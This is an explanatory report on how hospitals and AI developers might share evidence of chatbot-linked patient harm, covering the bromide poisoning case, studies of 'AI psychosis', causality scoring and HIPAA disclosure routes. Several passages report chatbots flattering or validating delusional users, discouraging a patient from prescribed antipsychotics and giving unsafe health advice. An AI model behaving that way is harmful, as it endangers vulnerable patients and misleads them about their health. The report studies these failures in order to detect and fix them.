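# Sharing evidence of AI-caused harm between health systems and AI developers while protecting patients

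## Hospital records and chat logs as two halves of the evidence

When an AI system contributes to a patient's injury, two organisations usually hold the evidence. The health system (a hospital, clinic network or public health service) has the record of the patient's illness and its outcome, while the AI developer (the company that trains or operates the model) has the record of what the user typed and what the model returned. Working out whether the AI played a part, and what to change, requires evidence from both. But medical notes and private conversations are highly sensitive, and privacy law restricts what a hospital may send to a company. Drug makers and regulators have exchanged reports of harm for decades, but most of the equivalent systems for chatbots do not exist yet.

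### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not at first mention any medicines or supplements. His blood chloride read 126 mmol/L, against a normal range of 98 to 108, but the reading was false because the laboratory's usual test registers bromide as chloride. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. With advice from poison control, his doctors settled on a diagnosis of bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century and is now rare.

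The man could explain what he had done only as he recovered. He had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, compared with a reference range upper limit of 7.3 mg/L. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after discharge he was stable without medication.

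The doctors, Eichenberger and colleagues, never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They guessed from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. In a retest reported in the news article *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, ChatGPT offered bromide only as a substitute in cleaning or disinfecting. The doctors suspect that the man had read about a swap meant for something like cleaning. It is therefore unclear whether the model recommended bromide as food, failed to ask what the chloride was for, or gave a passable chemistry answer that he misapplied. A developer would fix each of these problems differently, but a retest can't show which one occurred because a reply also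 depends on what the user typed earlier.

### Who holds what

In this case the hospital had the diagnosis, the laboratory values, the length of exposure and the outcome. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would have had the prompts, the replies, the model version and the account, if it had kept the conversation. Someone with only the hospital's file would see a poisoning that somehow involved a chatbot, while someone with only the chat log might see a question about chemistry.

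Patients can sometimes connect their hospital records with their chat logs themselves. Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI over what he describes as a religious mania that nearly killed him, went back through his own ChatGPT logs six months later, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). Other patients don't tell their clinicians what they tell a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

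*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the bromide case as an example of a kind of harm that existing oversight cannot detect. It argues that harmful advice from a chatbot leaves no record outside the platform, whereas a clinician's advice is entered in the chart, a harmful drug produces an adverse-event report, and a misleading advertisement stays in public view, where a regulator can act on it. Users have no channel for reporting harmful chatbot advice, and independent researchers have no way to measure its consequences.

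They argue that two obstacles make it nearly impossible to trace an injury to a particular output. The first is that only the company operating the model can see the exchange, and AI companies give researchers no technical means of accessing such data. The second is that a fluent, confident answer gives the reader no sign of error, so someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may never connect a late diagnosis with the chat.

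This perspective article relies on cases and analogies and does not count harms. It also treats a hidden exchange and a hidden injury as the same problem, though the bromide case shows that they differ. The doctors in that case recorded the injury in three weeks of hospital notes, but they could not see the exchange, and they learned of the link only because the patient recovered enough to tell them. DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right of access to their own health conversations, so that they can show a harmful one to a clinician. They also want somebody to collect and investigate such exchanges, as medicine does with adverse events. They do not trust companies to do this alone, since a firm that reports on itself decides what counts as a harm. They concede that this kind of openness would widen access to sensitive health data, and that any scheme must specify who sees what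 and under what protections.

### Consumer chatbots and hospital-deployed tools

The channels open to a hospital depend on how the AI reached the patient. A consumer chatbot is a general-purpose system that people use privately, as the man with bromism did. A hospital-deployed tool is bought or installed by the health system; DeVerna and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Google's Vertex AI Search for Healthcare as examples. These tools enter a setting that already has professional licensing, malpractice liability, medical-device regulation and institutional review, though these are imperfect. The hospital also has a contract with the supplier, which can name a person to call after an incident, require the supplier to preserve logs, and limit the supplier's use of patient data. The hospital knows which product it was running at the time and may have the output in its own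 files.

With a consumer chatbot the hospital has none of this. It is not the developer's customer, and it learns the product's name if the patient mentions it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to terms of service under which the product is not for diagnosing or treating any condition. People use it for health questions anyway, as Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports, and about a third of US adults said in a March 2026 poll that they use AI for health information or advice. Much of the harm that hospitals will see may therefore come from products they have no relationship with.

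### What a developer can see alone

Developers can learn a good deal from conversations without help from hospitals, provided they look for signs of harm. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators for a time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but not for self-harm or psychological distress, and the company missed the scale of the problem.

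*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI now also uses reasoning models to search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for exchanges in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then check whether ChatGPT did something that might explain the change. Conversations of this kind were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The models group the failures they find into themes and score each from 0 to 7 for severity. In tests, the more capable models' scores were closer to those of human experts.

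One of Sheahan's examples shows the limit of the method. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT supplied code that removed entire rows. The exchange looked normal until the user ran the code, lost the data and came back to complain. A man who is pleased with his new salt substitute has no reason to complain, and he may not return to the chat once he is in hospital with hallucinations.

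The same limit applies to the best-known figures on chatbots and mental health, which come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week around 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These categories overlap. Gizmodo calculated that 0.07% was about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) now puts weekly users at more than one billion. If the shares had stayed the same, at least 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show indicators of suicidal planning. It is unclear whether the shares did stay the same, since OpenAI has changed its models. In August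 2026, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the 2025 estimates, cautioning that they rest on OpenAI's internal classifiers and that nobody outside the company has verified them. A newer release, covered in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), is about time spent, not distress.

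OpenAI acknowledges that something so rare is hard to measure. Its system has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, which the company compares to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a million people will include 100 who are sick. A test that is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike would flag 99 of them, along with 9,999 healthy people, so only about 1% of the people it flags would have the disease.

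Better classifiers would reduce the false alarms, but they would still classify only text, and nobody examined these users. The estimates don't distinguish people who were already in treatment from those who fell ill for the first time, or people who felt better the next morning from those who died. They also don't show whether ChatGPT made anything worse, since people with psychosis use chatbots just as other people do. And they leave out any harm that occurs without visible distress, such as the bromide poisoning.

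### What hospital evidence would add

A hospital's account would first help the developer reproduce the failure. The date and product narrow down the model version, and the clinical history suggests what the patient asked. A developer that has the original conversation can rerun it to see whether the model still gives the same answer.

The developer can then look for similar conversations. It has little reason to search for people asking how to replace chloride in food until somebody reports that one of them was poisoned. After that, the search is easy to run and might find others who are still eating the substitute.

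Hospital cases would also make better tests of a fix. OpenAI now tests its fixes on its own evaluations. For one change to how ChatGPT uses context from earlier conversations, it reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. That figure grades replies and doesn't measure what happened to people. A test built from a documented injury at least starts from something that did happen. Getting a fix right matters a lot because a change to a model reaches all its users at once. When an update made GPT‑4o too eager to please, a problem OpenAI had not caught before launch, the company began rolling it back for everyone on 28 April 2025.

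Chat logs are probably weakest as evidence of severity. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that GPT‑4o told him to stay at home and limit his movement when he asked about dizziness and a tender groin. Benzinga (2026) reports that he was in hospital the next day with a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and that according to his lawsuit doctors linked the clot to his immobility. No court has ruled on the claim. Advice to rest would probably not score high on a severity scale of 0 to 7, but the medical record could show whether it contributed to the clot.

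### Four ways a patient can be exposed

How much a shared record reveals depends first on its form. Four terms recur in this field, and the legal distinctions between them vary by country.

| Form of the data | The bromide patient in that form | Who could still connect it to him |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Name, date of birth and hospital number beside the bromide level | Anyone who reads it |
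| Pseudonymised | A code in place of the name, with the clinical details intact | Whoever holds the key to the code; others, if the details are unusual enough |
| De-identified | A man in his sixties with bromism after using a chatbot, with no name or exact dates | Possibly someone who knows him, or a company that holds the chat |
| Aggregate | A yearly count of poisonings linked to chatbot advice | Usually nobody, unless the count is very small |

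The familiar danger is re-identification, in which a stranger or an acquaintance works out whom a nameless record describes. The published bromide report doesn't name the man, but it gives his age and mentions that he distilled his water at home, ate a restrictive vegetarian diet and studied nutrition in college. Those details might be enough for a former classmate to recognize him.

Developers can identify a patient from a hospital report more easily than strangers can, because they already hold the chat logs. A report that mentions sodium bromide, a salt substitute and an approximate month could lead OpenAI to one account, even without any conventional identifiers. This risk is hard to remove, since finding the faulty conversation also means finding the patient. Identification could also have consequences for the account. OpenAI sends conversations in which users appear to be planning to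 harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban those users. If a psychiatric diagnosis were attached to an account, the reviewers would learn of it.

Once a hospital has sent a report to a company, a judge or regulator can also demand it from the company. This can happen even in a lawsuit brought by someone other than the patient, because that person may want earlier reports of similar injuries to show that the company knew of the problem. A California court has coordinated a number of mental health cases over ChatGPT into one proceeding, and OpenAI has disclosed that lawyers plan to file more, so this is a practical concern for any hospital thinking of sending a report now.

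The last risk is that the data will be reused. DeVerna and colleagues warn that companies may retain what people tell chatbots about their health, train models on it, use it to target advertising or sell it, and that breaches may leak it. They list insurance discrimination and identity theft among the possible results. They also note that the rules protecting health information in medical settings don't cover mainstream chatbots. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which drew on leaked documents and real prompts, reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages, some sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Without a binding agreement, a hospital that sends a case report so that a developer can repair a fault has no assurance that the report won't be read and used in the same way.

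## How hospitals find and record harm linked to a chatbot

A hospital can only send a developer a case that someone has noticed and written down. When a chatbot is involved, recording and finding the case depends a good deal on luck. The patient has to mention the chatbot, the clinician has to think it important enough to record, and anyone who looks for such cases later has to search for the word the clinician used.

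### Searching the notes

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2026), Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched more than ten million staff notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings such as "ChatGBT". The Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region had treated these patients between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the team got the misspellings by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name.

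The search turned up 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 of them. In six, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about ways to self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on calories, and a few others had worse mania or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. The notes also described constructive uses. Petrova reports that 32 patients used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, as informal talk therapy or for company, and another 20 used them for practical tasks.

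The study can't show that a chatbot made anyone worse, because it has no evidence of how the same patients would have fared without one, and the assessors read clinicians' notes, not the conversations. It also doesn't give a rate of harm, because clinicians in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots, and a search built mostly around one brand will miss patients who used another. The Danish figure of 0.07% (38 divided by 54,000) matches OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence, since it is based on remarks in clinical notes over almost three years.

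Østergaard says the 38 cases are only a small part of the total. Mentions of potentially harmful use rose over the study period, though in Aarhus University's *New research* he attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The case counts also don't reliably show how common harmful use is relative to constructive use, because clinicians are probably more likely to record that a chatbot reinforced a delusion than that it explained a diagnosis.

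Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched its records from December 2022 to April 2026 using broader terms, including "AI". *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", a media label for delusions that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. Another 17 had neutral interactions, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Counting keyword matches alone would therefore have greatly overstated the number of cases. The term "ChatGPT" identified only 15 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, which suggests that the narrower Danish terms missed cases.

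The Vanderbilt raters also classified the AI's role, using four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous explains in Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). The AI is a catalyst if it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier if it worsens symptoms in someone with a documented history, a co-author if it encourages risky acts through a story that develops over time, and an object if the delusion is about it. Hospitals may apply these terms differently. The raters put 18 of the 28 patients in the amplifier group, but 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, so at least seven patients were both. The raters apparently used "amplifier" even for illnesses that had only just begun. A developer that received the label without the patient's history could not tell whether the hospital meant an established illness or a new one.

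### Why few cases reach the notes

Asking patients directly reveals far more chatbot use than searching old notes. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveyed new psychotherapy outpatients at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, over six months from October 2025. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. In the Danish records, the notes of about 0.2% of patients mentioned a chatbot. The patients and years differ, so this more than hundredfold gap doesn't measure how much chatbot use Danish clinicians missed, but unrecorded use is the most likely explanation for much of it. Among the Essen patients, 121 had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of them found it unhelpful.

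Many patients don't volunteer that they have used a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. These users were more likely than other young people to have discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months, so some of them probably had a chance to mention the chatbot and didn't. The paper adds that asking about AI use is not yet standard when a patient first arrives.

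If a patient does mention a chatbot, the remark is usually recorded as free text. Psychiatric Times (2025) proposed giving the record its own field for AI and chatbot use. There appears to be no diagnostic code for a chatbot's involvement, and no external-cause code, which records how an injury happened. None seems to be planned in the United States either. The tentative agenda for CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee Virtual Meeting* (2026), where officials consider changes to the US codes, covers hexane exposure, kratom and electric shock drowning but nothing on AI. A hospital could therefore code the bromide case as a poisoning, but not the advice that may have led to it.

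It is also possible that severe cases are rare. Torous treats psychosis and expected a wave of patients when the press began reporting on AI psychosis, but he told Harvard University that the wave never came. He thinks chatbots very rarely set off psychosis in someone who was not already developing it, and he warns that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia. His experience is good evidence against an epidemic. It is weaker evidence about milder or less obvious harm, because he is describing patients who come to hospital and say that AI caused their illness, whereas the man with bromism came in saying that his neighbour was poisoning him.

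Hospitals are also unsure about errors in the AI tools they run themselves. ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% didn't know. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note (37%), followed by decision support built into the health record and clinical chatbots (31% each). The survey is too small to give an error rate, and it covers little of what patients use at home. But because about a third of respondents didn't know whether they had seen an error, a low number of reports is weak evidence that errors are rare.

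### Asking the patient

Several psychiatrists have proposed questions that would reveal chatbot use. Psychiatric Times suggests asking every patient, in a neutral tone, whether they use chatbots, what they talk about, and whether they have followed any advice. It also suggests asking whether they have told a chatbot things they haven't told their doctor or family.

Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, offer a fuller interview guide. The name stands for the five topics it covers:

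- **AI use:** which tools the patient uses, how often, and what health information they share.
- **Why:** what the patient gets from AI that other people or services don't provide.
- **Attachment:** how the patient describes the relationship, and what it is like to be unable to use the AI.
- **Reality and risk:** whether AI has changed the patient's beliefs or treatment decisions, and whether they have discussed suicide or self-harm with it.
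- **Effect on functioning:** what has happened to sleep, work, relationships and treatment.

They point out that a note such as "uses ChatGPT" has little clinical use. Their sample note gives the hours per day, the purpose, any effect on beliefs or treatment decisions, and how the patient is coping. This would help the next clinician, but a developer could not use it to find or reproduce a faulty conversation. For that, the clinician would also need to record the dates and, if the patient knows it, the model version, and ask the patient to save the conversation before it disappears.

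Nobody has validated AWARE. Hudon and colleagues based it on their reading of the literature and intend it mainly for teaching, and they don't suggest that clinicians ask every patient every question. Because it is a psychiatric interview, it would be of little use for someone who arrives on a surgical ward after following bad advice about a swollen leg. A single question to all patients about whether they took any advice from an AI before they fell ill might find more of these cases with less effort.

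### Judging whether the chatbot contributed

Once a hospital has a suspected case, someone has to judge how likely it is that the chatbot contributed to the harm. Reviewers have long faced the same problem with drugs. They ask whether the harm came after the patient took the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped the drug, whether it returned when the patient restarted, and whether anything else could explain it. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* cites a count of 34 methods for judging cause from such answers, with no agreement on which is best.

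The WHO-UMC system relies on a reviewer's judgement of whether a drug caused a reaction. It comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme. A "possible" reaction has plausible timing, but something else could also explain it. For "probable", the reviewer must have ruled out other explanations, and the patient should have improved after stopping the drug. "Certain" normally requires the harm to return when the patient restarts it. The other categories are "unlikely" and two for cases that lack information. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture* applied these categories to a treatment that isn't a drug, so they can be used for more than medicines.

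The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, uses points instead. It has ten questions and a total score between −4 and +13, according to LiverTox, a US government reference on drug injuries to the liver. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Even with fixed points, two reviewers who used the scale on 225 suspected liver injuries agreed on only 45% of them.

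*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case from London involving a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event, he had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights, talked at length with ChatGPT-4o and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. The chatbot told him he had a "billion-pound brain", played down the possibility of mania and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice, and doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act.

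On a strict reading of the Naranjo instructions, the chatbot scores 0 as a cause of his mania. It gains a point because doctors observed the illness directly and loses one because the drugs could have caused it on their own. A generous reading adds one point for earlier published cases, two for timing and one for his improvement after the ward banned ChatGPT, for a total of 4. The result therefore ranges from "doubtful" to "possible". The improvement is weak evidence, since the ward also gave him olanzapine and sleeping tablets and he was no longer taking the other drugs. Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution speculative and drug use the more likely cause.

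That verdict covers only the mania. The evidence against the chatbot is stronger for his refusal of treatment, because the transcript contains the chatbot's advice and he gave that advice as a reason. It is still not conclusive, because he refused olanzapine again weeks later in a private unit, and the case report mentions no chatbot advice at that point. A reviewer should judge each harm separately, since a developer could fix the medication advice regardless of what caused the mania.

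The effects of stopping and restarting chatbot use are particularly hard to interpret. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who believed she was in contact with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She recovered, but later developed the same delusion and returned to hospital. This looks like the harm returning on re-exposure, but her first episode had also involved lost sleep and a prescribed stimulant, so a reviewer would need to know which of these had recurred. No doctor could ethically ask her to resume the conversations as a test. A patient who did resume might also be talking to a different model, because developers often replace their models.

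A conversation has no clear dose either. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, so there may be no single message from which to measure the timing. The patient's illness can also increase their chatbot use. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since it is unclear whether heavy chatbot use leads to psychosis or the other way round. The Naranjo questions about placebos and toxic blood levels don't apply to chatbots. Even in the bromide case, the blood level is evidence of the poisoning but not of ChatGPT's part in it.

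Harm from a chatbot is easier to review than harm from a drug in one respect, because a reviewer can read what the model told the patient. A developer can also run the same messages through another model. The London patient tried one of his prompts on a different chatbot, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This shows that a safer reply was possible, but not that he would have listened to it. Reviewers need the complete transcript to be fair to either side. ChatGPT also told him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin note that a separate chat, which they didn't have, might have shaped its tone.

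Most single cases will probably stay at "possible". They are still worth recording because, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, it typically takes more than one report to identify a signal, meaning a pattern that suggests a product may cause a harm. Reviewers can compare reports only if they contain enough of the same facts.

### The minimum content of a case report

The cases above suggest the following minimum. The last column concerns both strangers and a developer that already holds the chat.

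| Field | Why the recipient needs it | Does it make the patient easier to identify? |
|---|---|---|
| Product, model version if known, and whether the hospital supplied it | To test the right system and know who holds the logs | Very little for a widely used product |
| Dates and amount of use | To narrow down the version and find the conversation | Yes, especially exact dates |
| What the patient asked and what the model replied | To reproduce the failure | Yes; exact wording can lead the developer to the account |
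| What the patient did as a result | To connect the reply to the injury | Yes, if the act was unusual |
| Injury, key test results and outcome | To judge severity | Yes, if the condition is rare |
| Order of events, including stopping and restarting | To judge causation | Somewhat; days counted from first use reveal less than dates |
| Other possible causes, such as drugs, lost sleep or earlier illness | To weigh rival explanations | Yes, and these details are often the most sensitive |
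| Age band and sex | To see whether a particular group is at risk | A little; more with an exact age |
| Source of each fact: transcript, patient, relative or clinician's inference | To judge how reliable the report is | Rarely |
| Case number and a hospital contact | To ask further questions | Not directly, but it reveals the hospital |

A report to a developer can omit some details that belong in a medical journal. The London case report mentions the man's gambling debts, the death of a parent and his plan to leave his job for a music career. The debts and the death help a psychiatrist understand him, but OpenAI would not need them to find out why its model advised against an antipsychotic. The career plan is harder to leave out, because he discussed it with ChatGPT and the replies make less sense without it.

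## What US law allows a hospital to send to an AI developer

The main US law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule applies to health plans, nearly all hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. They may disclose protected health information, meaning health information that identifies a patient, only if the patient agrees in writing or the rule permits it. None of the permissions below requires a hospital to send a report.

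The rule has no category for AI developers, so a hospital has to fit the developer into one written for someone else, such as a drug maker or a billing contractor. Two cases show how this differs between a consumer chatbot and a tool deployed by a hospital. In the first, the doctors of the man with bromism might want to tell OpenAI what happened to him. In the second, which is invented, a hospital has bought an ambient scribe. A doctor says "fifteen milligrams", the scribe writes "fifty" in the draft note, nobody notices, and the patient takes an overdose.

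The section numbers in the table refer to Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Route | Who may receive the data | What the hospital may send | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient authorisation (164.508) | Anyone the patient names | Whatever the signed form describes | The form states the purpose and an expiry date; the patient can revoke it |
| Public health authority (164.512(b)(1)(i)) | An agency with legal authority to collect reports of disease or injury, or its contractor | Identifiable information | Only what the purpose requires |
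| FDA-regulated product (164.512(b)(1)(iii)) | The company responsible for the product | Identifiable information | The purpose concerns quality, safety or effectiveness; only what it requires |
| Serious threat (164.512(j)) | Someone able to prevent or lessen the threat | Identifiable information | The hospital believes in good faith that the threat is serious and imminent and the disclosure necessary |
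| Business associate contract (164.504(e)) | A contractor working for the hospital | Identifiable information | A written contract limits what the contractor may do with it |
| Limited data set (164.514(e)) | Anyone who signs a data use agreement | Records without names, contact details or account numbers; dates and town can stay | For research, public health or health care operations; the recipient may not identify or contact anyone |
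| De-identified data (164.514(a) and (b)) | Anyone | Records that no longer point to a person | None under HIPAA once the data meet the standard |

### The route for FDA-regulated products

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices and relies on hospitals to report the injuries these products cause. When officials were drafting the Privacy Rule, some commenters worried that it would obstruct these reports. The government responded by letting hospitals disclose patient information directly to companies under FDA jurisdiction, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*.

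Under eCFR's *§ 164.512*, the exception applies only if the product is FDA-regulated, the recipient is responsible for it, and the purpose relates to its quality, safety or effectiveness. Permitted purposes include reporting adverse events or problems with a product's use or labelling, recalling products, and monitoring them after they go on sale. For example, if an insulin pump appears to have delivered too much insulin, the hospital can give the manufacturer the patient's details and answer its questions without the patient's consent.

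The hospital doesn't need to prove that the product caused the injury. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, explains in *Is a covered entity permitted to disclose protected health information* that a hospital usually only suspects a link when it files a report. Finding out more almost always requires going back to the hospital and sometimes to the patient. If hospitals reported only the cases they were sure of, regulators and manufacturers would lose much of their safety data.

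This would suit the bromide case well, since the doctors could not prove ChatGPT's role and the purpose is plainly safety. But the case may not meet the first condition, because it is unclear whether ChatGPT is an FDA-regulated product.

### Whether a consumer chatbot is a medical device

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A *Science & Tech Spotlight* published on 20 November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports that the FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. A product can be a device without being authorised, so the lack of authorisation does not rule out the HIPAA exception for chatbots.

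Some devices need no authorisation. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains that many lower-risk devices are exempt from review before sale, although their makers must still register them and report adverse events. For other low-risk software, the agency chooses not to enforce the device rules. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) still calls these products devices, and distinguishes them from software outside the legal definition. A company might also be selling a device without the authorisation it needs. The HIPAA exception depends on FDA jurisdiction, so it doesn't cover software that is not a device. It doesn't mention authorisation, so on a literal reading it covers all of the devices described here.

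The FDA has not decided how to classify general-purpose chatbots. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, the agency asks how it should assess such devices before and after sale. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI now used in health care may lie outside its focus, but it doesn't identify which functions are devices. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

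There is a good argument that some chatbots are already devices. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from how the company markets, designs and offers it, so a disclaimer alone doesn't decide whether the product is a device. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* lists products presented as providing mental health care, including a "Licensed trauma therapist" on Character.AI. A company would struggle to argue that it doesn't intend such a product for treatment. At an advisory committee meeting covered by Law360, FDA officials discussed how to test generative AI for mental health as a device.

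An exclusion for decision-support software is unlikely to help these companies. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress removed certain functions from the device definition, but only those that meet its criteria. One criterion is that the software supports a health professional, so a chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

The case is weaker for a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that people use general chatbots for emotional support even though companies don't design or market them for companionship, and how customers use a product is not the same as what its maker intends. OpenAI's terms also disclaim diagnosis and treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include model developers, asked the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device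 Framework* (2026) not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. A broad reading of that definition based on what people ask would be hard to limit to chatbots, since people also ask search engines medical questions.

Whether a chatbot counts as a device also depends on the content of the conversation. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, and the man with bromism was healthy when he asked about his diet, or possibly just about chemistry. ChatGPT's advice to the London patient to refuse an antipsychotic looks much more like treatment. But the same product gave both answers, and a hospital can't easily tell whether one conversation makes it a device. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA lists unclear boundaries of intended use among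 the risks of generative AI.

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his mental health treatment. Even if he wins, a breach of state law on medical advice would not make ChatGPT a device under federal law.

A hospital could therefore make a reasonable case for using the FDA route with a chatbot that its maker sells as a therapist, whether or not the FDA has authorised it. Using that route with ChatGPT would be much riskier. If HHS later decided that ChatGPT was not FDA-regulated, the hospital would have disclosed a patient's record unlawfully and might have to notify the patient of a breach. The rule presumes good faith when a hospital relies on the serious-threat exception, but not when it uses the FDA route.

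Even a therapy chatbot that is clearly a device may run on another company's model. The FDA evaluates the finished device and holds its manufacturer responsible, so the hospital could report to the company that sells the chatbot but not directly to the company that trained the model. The FDA has suggested a voluntary file in which model developers would describe their models to the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a file would not authorise the model for any device use and that the device's manufacturer would remain responsible for safety. The manufacturer could pass the hospital's report on to the model developer, since HIPAA generally doesn't bind device manufacturers that receive such reports.

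### The hospital's transcription tool

The scribe may not be a device either. According to the Digital Medicine Society, software functions associated with certified health record systems are not devices as long as their makers don't intend them for interpretation or diagnosis. Writing "fifty" for "fifteen" is a transcription error. If the same product also suggested a diagnosis, that function could be a device even though the transcription function was not. The hospital would therefore need to know which function had failed.

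The scribe's supplier is the hospital's business associate, a contractor that handles protected health information on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital doesn't need the FDA route. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also covers subcontractors, so an AI developer whose model processes the recordings for the supplier is normally a business associate too, even if the hospital has never dealt with it. If the contract covers this, the hospital can send the supplier the recording, the draft note and the correction so that the supplier can find the fault.

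The contract also can't let the supplier use the recording in a way HIPAA would forbid the hospital, with narrow exceptions such as the supplier's own administration. Repairing the hospital's scribe is well within those limits. Training a model for other customers is much less clearly allowed, unless the patient authorises it or the supplier properly de-identifies the recording before using it.

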